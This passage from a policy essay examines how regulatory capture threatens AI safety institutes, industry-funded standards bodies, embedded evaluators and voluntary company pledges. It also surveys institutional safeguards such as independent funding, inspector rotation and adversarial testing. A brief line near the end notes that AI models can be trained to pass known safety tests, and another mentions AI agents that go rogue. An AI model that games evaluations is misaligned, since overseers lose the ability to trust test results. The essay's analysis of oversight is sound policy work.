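Both bodies depend on the companies they test. The British founding paper said the institute's research would depend on access to the companies' systems. The leading companies pledged priority access in 2023, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Access later increased, and in October 2026 the AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models after work with developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national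 defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the companies still choose whether to grant it. After warning of a dangerous tipping point, Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

A company that can refuse access to its models has leverage over the institute that tests them, even if it never threatens to refuse. An institute that publishes a damaging report informs the public about one model but risks losing access to the next, which may be more dangerous. Its managers could decide in good faith to word the report gently. The public could not then tell whether a gentle report meant that the model was safe or that the institute was protecting its access.

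The two institutes also needed people who understood the models, and most of them had worked for the companies. Geoffrey Irving, an early senior recruit in Britain, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of AI safety, had also worked at OpenAI. The British institute's founding paper invited companies to lend staff. Drawing staff from the companies brings the same risk of cultural capture as hiring reactor inspectors from the nuclear industry, although some of these recruits had spent years warning about the technology and could as easily err towards caution. The institutes test too few models for anyone to check for favouritism as the patent office study did.

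Companies have also asked governments to spend more on the bodies that oversee them. OpenAI wanted more money and support for the American centre. The trade association techUK had asked for a larger budget for the British institute, and in *Budget Bytes* (2026) it called the £120 million "a welcome win". Companies may sincerely want competent testers. They may also prefer a well-funded advisory body over a regulator with veto power. Their reaction to a proposal to let the institute block releases would help distinguish the two motives.

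The same budget created a National AI Biosecurity Initiative with £165 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models. At list price, their contribution could exceed the government's, though the credits cost the companies less than that to provide. The initiative is separate from the institute and uses AI to detect biological threats, so it is more a customer of the companies than their inspector. But a government that relies on a company's gift in one programme may find it harder to criticise that company in another.

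### A regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the AI industry would fund. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is private, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes conduct rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion generally puts a firm out of business. Members' fees pay for most of this work. The SEC, the federal stock market regulator, must approve FINRA's rules, can overturn its penalties, and inspects its work. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

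Such a body is attractive for AI because it could pay close to industry salaries and revise its standards faster than Congress can pass a law. Its members also can't shop for a lenient regulator, as American savings banks did before 2008, because they must all pay and have no second body to join.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows how the model can fail. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one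 eighth. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its dealers and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD had to strengthen its supervision and give the public more weight in its governance.

Christie and Schultz found the problem in published prices, and the SEC had the power to force a correction. If an AI standards body had a weak test for dangerous capabilities, there would be no comparable public data to reveal it. The body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which spreads its costs over more than 3,000 firms. A handful of companies would provide most of its funding, and losing any one of them could wreck its budget. Those same companies would help decide which safety tests a new competitor had to pass, much as Stigler would have predicted.

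The SEC, the public agency that oversees FINRA, may be the most important part of that model to copy. The AI institutes cannot currently play that role. The American centre, for example, has no power over companies and spends about $10 million a year.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. This was the first of three steps, followed by coordination among companies on the pace of progress and then cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.

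Outside testers usually receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model for months, and the testers have to rely on the company's account of what happened. An evaluator working on site could watch training as it happened, read incident logs and hear about a worrying result before anyone had polished the report.

An embedded evaluator would answer to an outside organisation, unlike Boeing's representatives, so a closer parallel is the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. These inspectors have a legal right to be there, and the commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators invited into an AI company have no such right. They would see its engineers every day, and the company could decline to renew the arrangement.

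Much therefore depends on who the evaluators are. METR, a Californian non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, is an obvious candidate, but its independence is disputed. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment is a good answer to the charge that companies buy its conclusions, because it removes the incentive that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat.

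METR's independence from the developers it assesses is still open to question. It exists to test models, so free access to them is valuable, and it cannot get that access elsewhere. Its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and its staff belong to the same small professional community as the safety teams they assess. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

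METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and it doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything important. But the more a company lets an evaluator see, the more reason it has to insist on approving what the evaluator publishes. Embedded evaluators would see more than anyone, so their contracts would have to specify which findings they could publish without permission and whom they could tell if the company objected.

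### Audits by promise and by law

On 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. They made voluntary commitments on internal model evaluations, independent audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until early 2027, to recommend how the federal government should respond to the risks and opportunities.

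The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. It might still help, because a public promise gives journalists and employees a standard to hold the company to, and boards that ask for audits may learn things their executives would have withheld. But a promise to be audited achieves little if the company can pick an undemanding auditor and keep the report private.

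Illinois and California have passed laws that address outside audits of AI developers. California's SB 1047 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed the next year, requires them to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

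Even a compulsory audit would have the same weakness as the Gujarat scheme if developers chose and paid their auditors. Repeat checks would also be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, because a second auditor would need the company's permission, the same model and a lot of computing power. Congress could override state audit laws, as most leading developers wanted in 2025.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

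Without binding rules, AI companies have relied on limits they set for themselves. These limits were supposed to partly substitute for regulation, and they can drift just as a regulator's goals can.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it requires regular risk reports.

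Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would help nobody if the company stopped on its own while competitors carried on. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt similar limits and that governments would make them binding, but the US government had moved towards competition and growth instead.

Whether the argument is right depends on what the competitors do. Suppose a careful company does 30% of the most advanced development and competitors do the rest. In this invented example, each 10% of the total adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe if the careful company does it, and 0.2 points if a competitor does. The total yearly risk is 1.7%.

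| Share of the careful company's work that competitors take over if it pauses | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All | 2.0% |
| Half | 1.7% |
| None | 1.4% |

Assuming a company is twice as careful as its competitors, its pause makes the world safer only if they take over less than half of its work. Nobody knows how much they would take over, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge whether it is twice as careful. The calculation also leaves out any effect the pause might have as an example. A company that stopped at a limit it had set in advance might persuade a government that the danger was real.

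Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, which counts in favour of calling it a revision. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would hurt the company. The new condition removes the pledge in that case. On this point "goal drift" seems the fairer description, even if everyone involved sincerely believed that the old promise had become useless.

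The company can still slow down. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety. That was a real setback in a fast race. But the company decides when a voluntary delay ends, and outsiders cannot tell whether the old pledge would have required a longer one.

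### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit, without having to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns, at 100 times the stake for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the subsidiary. If an early stake of $10 million had grown to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have got the other $2 billion.

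OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits in October 2025. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn unlimited profits but must consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's board. OpenAI argued that advanced AI needed far more capital than its founders had imagined, and that investors providing that much expected ordinary shares. It also pointed out that the foundation's stake, then worth about $130 billion, would make it one of the richest charities in the world.

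OpenAI needed capital because it had chosen to compete in building the largest models. An organisation that takes on increasingly expensive work can always argue that it can no longer meet its costs within its old limits. The Tennessee Valley Authority made a similar compromise to protect its electricity programme.

In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. A charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, and after talks with them OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. The final terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. That protection may be weak, because the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members at the start.

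No official had comparable power over Anthropic's pledge. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not prevent the developer from weakening the framework.

### What the record can show by December 2026

Comparing the old and new texts shows which duties and promises have disappeared, but it is much harder to tell what difference that has made. Nobody outside the companies knows how many releases a tester has delayed or which warnings a developer ignored. The embedded evaluators and the accord's audits are too recent to judge.

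Congressional investigations may produce better evidence about the American centre. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they can demand the centre's unpublished evaluations and its correspondence with the White House. They will have partisan reasons to look for interference, so the documents will be more reliable than the speeches about them.

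The British government has promised £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit publishes its findings, researchers could check whether the AI Security Institute had tested the same models beforehand, and whether it had warned of the behaviour that caused the incident.

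## Design features proposed as safeguards

Metzger (2011) argues in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from, so the founders of a safety body have to decide what it needs protection from. A long fixed term, for example, may free officials from ministers' influence but leave them just as ready to believe the engineers they meet every week.

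American lawyers long treated protection from dismissal as the main sign of independence. In *Insulating Agencies*, Barkow (2010) argued that agencies also need to withstand pressure from one well-organised side, and she identified five neglected features that help. The devices she discusses include secure funding, limits on the jobs officials can hold before and after their service, a role for other agencies and state governments, and the means to publish findings that the public will notice.

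Bagley (2010) replied in *Agency Hygiene* that such design features make capture harder but do little for an agency that is already captured. Voters rarely reward legislators for rebuilding an agency, and the groups that benefit from its weakness will fight the attempt, so most safeguards have to be in place from the start.

### Separating promotion from safety

Founders can avoid a dual mandate by giving the job of promoting the industry to another department and keeping the regulator's budget and senior appointments independent of that department. Japan's nuclear regulators before and after 2012 are the best evidence that this helps, although separation did not enable the new regulator to detect falsified data by itself.

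The department that promotes the industry may later regain its influence over the regulator through joint committees and appointments, as the Energy Department has at the NRC. A regulator whose only duty is to prevent accidents may also refuse too many applications. One remedy is to require it to publish the cost of its delays while keeping safety as its only aim.

### Money that nobody can withhold

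Who pays a regulator matters less than who can stop paying, because whoever can cut off its income can bargain with it. American savings banks paid the Office of Thrift Supervision and could leave it for another regulator. Nuclear reactor operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but they have no other regulator to choose, and Congress decides the size of that budget. Compulsory fees therefore remove most of the industry's leverage but not the politicians'.

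When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it protected the director from dismissal and let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court ended the director's protection in 2020. This left the independent funding of little use as a safeguard, because a president could replace the person who requests it. In February 2025 a new acting director asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter, and Congress then cut the cap by almost half.

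A body that guards against extreme risks could receive an endowment, or a budget fixed by formula for ten years. Either would protect it from gradual cuts in years when no disaster occurs. But a body with guaranteed money can carry on long after it has stopped being useful.

### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

An official who can lose his post over an unwelcome decision has a reason to avoid making one. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal are meant to remove that reason, and staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once. Hanretty and Koop found that legal protection increases independence in practice. The main drawback of legal protection is that it also shields officials who depart from the law.

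In the United States, protection from dismissal without cause is now largely unavailable to the heads of agencies that regulate private firms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when designing dozens of commissions.

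Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He argued that officials answer to the president, "and the President to the people", only if the president has this power. He added that agencies outside the president's control often end up more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress and past presidents had deliberately kept some functions at a distance from party politics, and she gave the management of nuclear energy as her first example.

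The ruling directly concerns only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar provisions elsewhere are on "precarious legal footing". National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads the decision as covering the NRC. Christopher Hanson's claim that his dismissal from the NRC was illegal would probably fail now. The same article adds that a president can enforce White House review of draft rules by removing any commissioner who refuses to submit them, and that limits on how many commissioners may come from one party are in doubt.

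In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve and left its governors protected. The Court relied on the central bank's unusual history, which no nuclear or biosafety regulator shares.

The Court described binding rules, in-house judgements and lawsuits against private parties as executive power. A US safety commission may therefore have to give up these powers to keep its protection. A body that only investigates and advises might keep it, but that exception seems narrow. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026), the dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies at risk, although that board can only investigate accidents and recommend changes.

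Staff below the commissioners are less secure too. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that the administration had moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without normal civil service protection. An appeals court was due in autumn 2026 to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges, a case with implications for other federal workers, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

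The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote for a commission to act. At a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the other party. This works only if the party limit survives and the president fills the minority seats.

A four-vote rule also makes it harder for a commission to act. Deadlock over a license is fairly safe because the new reactor stays shut, but deadlock over ordering repairs at a running reactor leaves the danger in place. Congress could require four votes to relax a precaution and three to impose one, though the commission would then tend to become stricter over time whether or not the danger grew.

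### Experts, and what to pay them

An agency with its own specialists and laboratories can check a firm's figures instead of accepting them, which reduces information capture. Competitive pay helps recruit specialists and narrows the gap between officials' salaries and what they could earn in the jobs they might hope to get by being lenient. The patent office research suggests that the hope of such jobs affects officials' decisions, but it did not test whether higher pay would have changed those decisions.

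Since 2002, Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay its staff more than ordinary civil servants earn, but hundreds still left to represent clients before it. A public agency can't outbid a leading AI company, but it may not need to, because some people accept less money for interesting work in the public interest. It still needs enough people to replace those who leave.

Hiring experts can increase cultural capture, because many of them formed their sense of what is normal while working at the firms they will oversee. Barkow's limits on earlier and later employment address this, but strict limits would exclude many of the experts in a small field. An agency can instead recruit from several backgrounds, such as universities, foreign regulators and related industries, and keep new staff away from their former employers for a few years.

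### Random assignment and rotation

Assigning inspectors at random stops firms from choosing lenient ones. Rotating inspectors every few years limits friendships and makes it less certain that a favour will be returned. Suppose three inspectors in ten are lenient. If each plant keeps the same inspector permanently, 30% of plants never see a strict one. If the agency draws an inspector at random for each visit, a plant's chance of three lenient visits in a row is under 3%.

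Rotating inspectors between plants works much less well against a shared mistake than against one inspector's mistake. If nine inspectors in ten wrongly believe that a certain valve can't fail, there is a 73% chance that three randomly chosen inspectors in a row will all believe it. An inspector who is new to a plant may also miss changes that a colleague with five years there would have noticed.

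The Gujarat trial supports random assignment only in combination with central payment and re-checks. The American bank research is evidence against alternating a strict team with a lenient one. For a very dangerous site, it may be better to keep one inspector who knows it well and add a second, chosen at random, for each major inspection.

### Publishing reasons and disagreement

An agency that has to publish its reasons can't change a standard or, like Japan's old nuclear regulator, ignore a danger without leaving a record. Legislators and journalists can also use published dissent to find where to look, even when they can't judge the technical argument.

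Boyd and Wilson argue for openness with an example from New Zealand. In 2021 lawyers took legal action against the country's Climate Change Commission over an alleged error in its calculations. A court later rejected the claim, but the lawyers could make it only because the commission had published its method.

Publication can also make discussion less frank. Since 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have known that full transcripts of their meetings will appear after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement in meetings after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found that newer members conformed more but came better prepared, and they judged the overall effect to be good. A safety body could therefore publish its votes, reasons and formal dissents at once and keep the discussion private for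 some years.

Agencies also need to protect internal dissent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a decision, and James Kwak has suggested that agencies appoint official devil's advocates. But if everyone expects the devil's advocate to lose, the role may only reassure colleagues that they have heard the other side.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Officials can also claim that merely embarrassing findings are dangerous, so someone who has security clearance but works outside the agency needs to check what it withholds.

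### A funded public advocate

Regulators get better results from honest firms if they forgive mistakes that the firms admit and fix. But this discretion also lets officials go easy on friends. In a 1991 article on "tripartism", Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed keeping the cooperation and adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

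Other groups could compete for this role, so capturing one would achieve little. In the earlier retrofit example, a firm would spend up to $100 million to hide an inspector's finding. If ten groups can read the inspector's file and each would keep quiet for a $15 million donation, silencing them all would cost $150 million, so fitting the equipment would be cheaper.

An advocate for future people would need public money, since Wagner's account of information capture predicts that volunteers will be overwhelmed by paperwork. Many American states already fund an office to represent consumers when electricity companies ask for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such an office allowed companies somewhat lower profits. This is encouraging, but future people can't complain if their advocate does nothing, as consumers can when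 they notice their bills.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a zealous group could ruin the cooperation they wanted to protect. If the group prosecutes every mistake that firms admit, firms will stop admitting mistakes. A group that depends on donations may also benefit from public alarm.

Secret information is another obstacle. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance can call on a panel of outside lawyers with security clearance to argue against the government, and a biosafety office could use a similar panel. But the court largely decides when to hear from these lawyers, whereas an advocate for future people would need the right to intervene without an invitation.

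### Reviewing inaction

Most checks on American regulators apply when they act. An agency that proposes a rule has to collect evidence, answer comments and justify the costs to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). An agency that ignores a danger has to do almost none of this, and courts rarely force it to act. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the system therefore restrains overactive agencies but misses inaction, the more common failure with catastrophic risks.

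He says these risks are neglected because foreigners and future people can't vote, no particular agency is responsible for many of the risks, and people reason badly about small probabilities. A one in a million yearly chance of an asteroid strike hardly matters during a politician's career, but it adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

Livermore proposes that the president order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, led by OIRA with a group drawn from other agencies. The public would help identify dangers and possible responses. The reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs and send recommendations to agencies or Congress. After clearing the backlog, they would repeat the review regularly.

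There are modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" urging agencies to act, and one of them helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that neither effort had overwhelming results, and that both may have diverted staff from more valuable work.

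He also warns that OIRA is already overstretched and that the review would need the president's support. If the president wants to promote the dangerous industry, the review would be controlled by the people whose inaction it is meant to examine. The findings would also depend on how OIRA values the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing $1 trillion of damage in 200 years is worth about $2.7 billion today. At 7%, it is worth about $1.3 million, less than the review might cost.

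Bagley suggests a different outside check, a permanent office that investigates and reports on capture across the federal government. Existing watchdogs are poorly suited to this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) mostly works at the request of congressional committees, whose members may contribute to capture. Inspectors general know their own agencies well but concentrate on fraud and waste.

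The office would find it hard to tell capture from other causes of regulatory failure. After a gas pipeline exploded in California in 2010, critics doubted the federal pipeline regulator, but Bagley lists several possible explanations besides capture. The regulator may have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, state agencies may have let it down, or preventing every explosion may have been too expensive. Bagley would place the office in the executive branch to make it independent of Congress. Since *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its head, so the office would be better at exposing industry influence than White House influence.

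### Scheduled mandate reviews

A fixed review date makes someone check whether a mandate still fits the current danger. It also gives reformers a chance to act without waiting for a disaster.

The effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if the legislature misses it. Until 2023, an American programme inspected security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to keep terrorists from using their stocks. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme's legal authority before it expired, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The authority lapsed in July 2023 and the inspections stopped.

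When a mandate comes up for review, it is safer to let it continue until the legislature votes to change it. But legislators may then ignore the review, so the law could require them to debate its findings and vote within a few months. Firms can also time their lobbying to a scheduled review, and an agency may treat them more leniently beforehand. Adding reviews at unpredictable times, for example after a sharp rise in near misses, would make both harder.

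### When insulation protects a mistake

All these devices assume that the body should be hard to influence, but that is a serious disadvantage if its view of the danger is wrong. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warned that a small and unrepresentative group of scholars had shaped the study of existential risk around its own values. What counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on which future one hopes for, and estimates of its probability rest on very little data. They also feared that measures meant to reduce a speculative danger could create new ones, such as intrusive surveillance. They wanted a wider range of people to help judge the risks and choose the responses.

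The argument was about a field of research, but it applies with more force to a body with legal powers. Suppose its founders are 90% confident that a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and 10% confident that the chance is 1 in 10,000. If the lower figure is right and their only evidence is years without a catastrophe, they would need about 220 such years before they thought the two figures equally likely. Staff chosen for sharing the founders' concern would change their minds even more slowly. Guaranteed funding and long terms would protect them throughout, while the public lost whatever benefits the technology could have offered. The same protections would keep a body that wrongly thought a technology harmless just as secure until a catastrophe happened.

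As in the dispute over the NRC, the objection is also about who has the right to decide how much risk is acceptable. *The executive branch needs an executive* (Rogers, 2026) argues that the president should control agencies because voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner. This is a good argument against letting a commission choose its own goals, but a weaker one for presidential control over each decision, because voters choose a president for many reasons and hardly ever because of a single decision such as a laboratory licence. Even Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

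One proposed safeguard is to prevent the people who measure a risk from also deciding how much of it is acceptable. The British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England decides which interest rate will meet it. Parliament could similarly decide how much risk a laboratory may impose on the public, and leave inspectors to judge whether a particular laboratory exceeds that limit. The comparison is imperfect because everyone can see whether inflation is on target, but a one-in-a-million risk can only be estimated. The inspectors who estimate it therefore keep some power over the goal.

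Another safeguard is to let politicians overrule the body, but only in public. Canada's finance minister can give the central bank a written order on monetary policy, which the government must publish. No minister has ever used this power. A similar rule could require a government that wanted to relax a safety decision to publish its order and reasons 60 days before the order took effect, so that voters would know who was responsible. Scheduled reviews also provide a regular chance to correct the body's mandate, if people outside the body conduct them.

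Citizens chosen by lot could help decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2019, France brought together 150 people to propose climate measures. After nine months they had produced 149, many of which the government later weakened or dropped. This suggests that ordinary people can work through a difficult subject, but a government can still ignore their conclusions. Whoever chooses the experts who brief a panel has great influence over it, and for extreme risks most of those experts may come from the small field that Cremer and Kemp criticised. A citizens' panel should therefore hear from sceptics and be free to call its own witnesses, although it would still not include foreigners or future people.

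These replies answer the objection better for goals than for inspections. There is a strong case for letting elected politicians or a citizens' panel revise the level of acceptable risk, but much less reason to let them alter an inspector's finding that a seal is broken.

### Substitutes for missing feedback

No arrangement of terms and budgets tells officials whether their safeguards work. For that they need evidence that arrives more often than disasters do.

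Near-miss reports are the cheapest source of information about hazards. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The American government soon created a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation usually avoids a penalty.

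The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety because it falls both when fewer things go wrong and when staff stop reporting. Bonuses for low numbers give managers a reason to discourage reporting. An agency should therefore investigate a sudden fall in reports. Injury counts can also mislead. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting executives were congratulating its crew on seven years without a serious injury, but that record was little guide to the chance of a blowout.

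Drills test whether people can carry out a plan. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus found that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, seven months after its first COVID-19 lockdown began. The exercise also simulated only influenza, so it did not test whether the plans suited another virus.

Drills are more informative when participants don't know the scenario and their managers face no penalty for an honest failure. If careers depend on the result, people will prepare for the drill instead of the emergency. In 2003 guards at Y-12, an American plant that stores uranium for nuclear weapons, did suspiciously well against a mock attack. The Energy Department's Inspector General found that some of them had seen simulations of the attack beforehand.

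In an adversarial test, someone tries to defeat the safeguards. In 2007 GAO investigators invented a company and obtained a real NRC licence for radioactive material within a month. They then altered the licence so that they could order far more than the original allowed. The test revealed the weakness before any terrorist used it. Boyd and Wilson similarly argue that if independent experts had tried to find flaws in New Zealand's pandemic plan, they might have noticed that it was built too heavily around influenza.

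Testers can also estimate how many errors inspectors miss by secretly planting harmless ones in laboratories' inventories. Suppose inspectors find 16 of 20 planted errors, along with 40 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, inspectors catch about 80% of errors, so there were probably about 50 real errors and inspectors missed about ten.

Repeated tests lose value once people learn the testers' habits. Inspectors may get good at spotting planted errors, and an AI company may train its model to pass a known safety test. Changing the tests and the testers helps, but a high score should never be the only reason to relax a rule.

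### The safeguards compared

The ratings below concern how well each safeguard works in practice. None has direct evidence that it prevents extreme catastrophes.

| Safeguard | Threat addressed | New weakness created | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating promotion from safety | Dual mandate | Excessive caution; influence can return informally | Moderate: institutional histories |
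| Funding nobody can withhold | Pressure through the budget | A useless body can survive | Moderate for the threat, weak for the remedy |
| Fixed terms and protection from dismissal | Coalitional drift | Officials can follow their own aims | Moderate for independence, weak for better decisions; now doubtful in US law |
| In-house experts and competitive pay | Information capture; favours for future employers | Cultural capture through recruitment | Moderate for the threat, weak for pay as a remedy |
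| Random assignment and rotation | Choosing lenient inspectors; personal ties | Less knowledge of each site | Strong for random assignment combined with central pay and re-checks; mixed for rotation |
| Publishing reasons and dissent | Secret concessions; gradual loosening of standards | Less frank discussion; release of dangerous details | Moderate, mainly from central banking |
| Funded public advocate | Deals between regulator and firm | Zealous litigation; capture of the advocate | Moderate for electricity prices, untested for extreme risks |
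| Review of inaction | Neglected risks | Control by the White House; false precision about the future | Weak: modest precedents |
| Permanent office to investigate capture | Capture that has already taken hold | Dependence on whoever appoints its head | Untested |
| Scheduled mandate reviews | Outdated mandates; entrenched mistakes | Regular chances to weaken or end the body | Weak: individual cases |
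| Citizens' panels | Experts imposing their own values | Influence of whoever briefs the panel; no power to enforce its conclusions | Moderate for informed debate, weak for effect on policy |
| Near-miss reports | Lack of feedback | Pressure to report less | Moderate, mainly from aviation |
| Drills | Plans that work only on paper | Preparing for the drill instead of the emergency | Moderate for finding weaknesses, weak for getting them fixed |
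| Adversarial tests | Overconfidence; missed faults | Training for the test | Moderate for finding known kinds of weakness |
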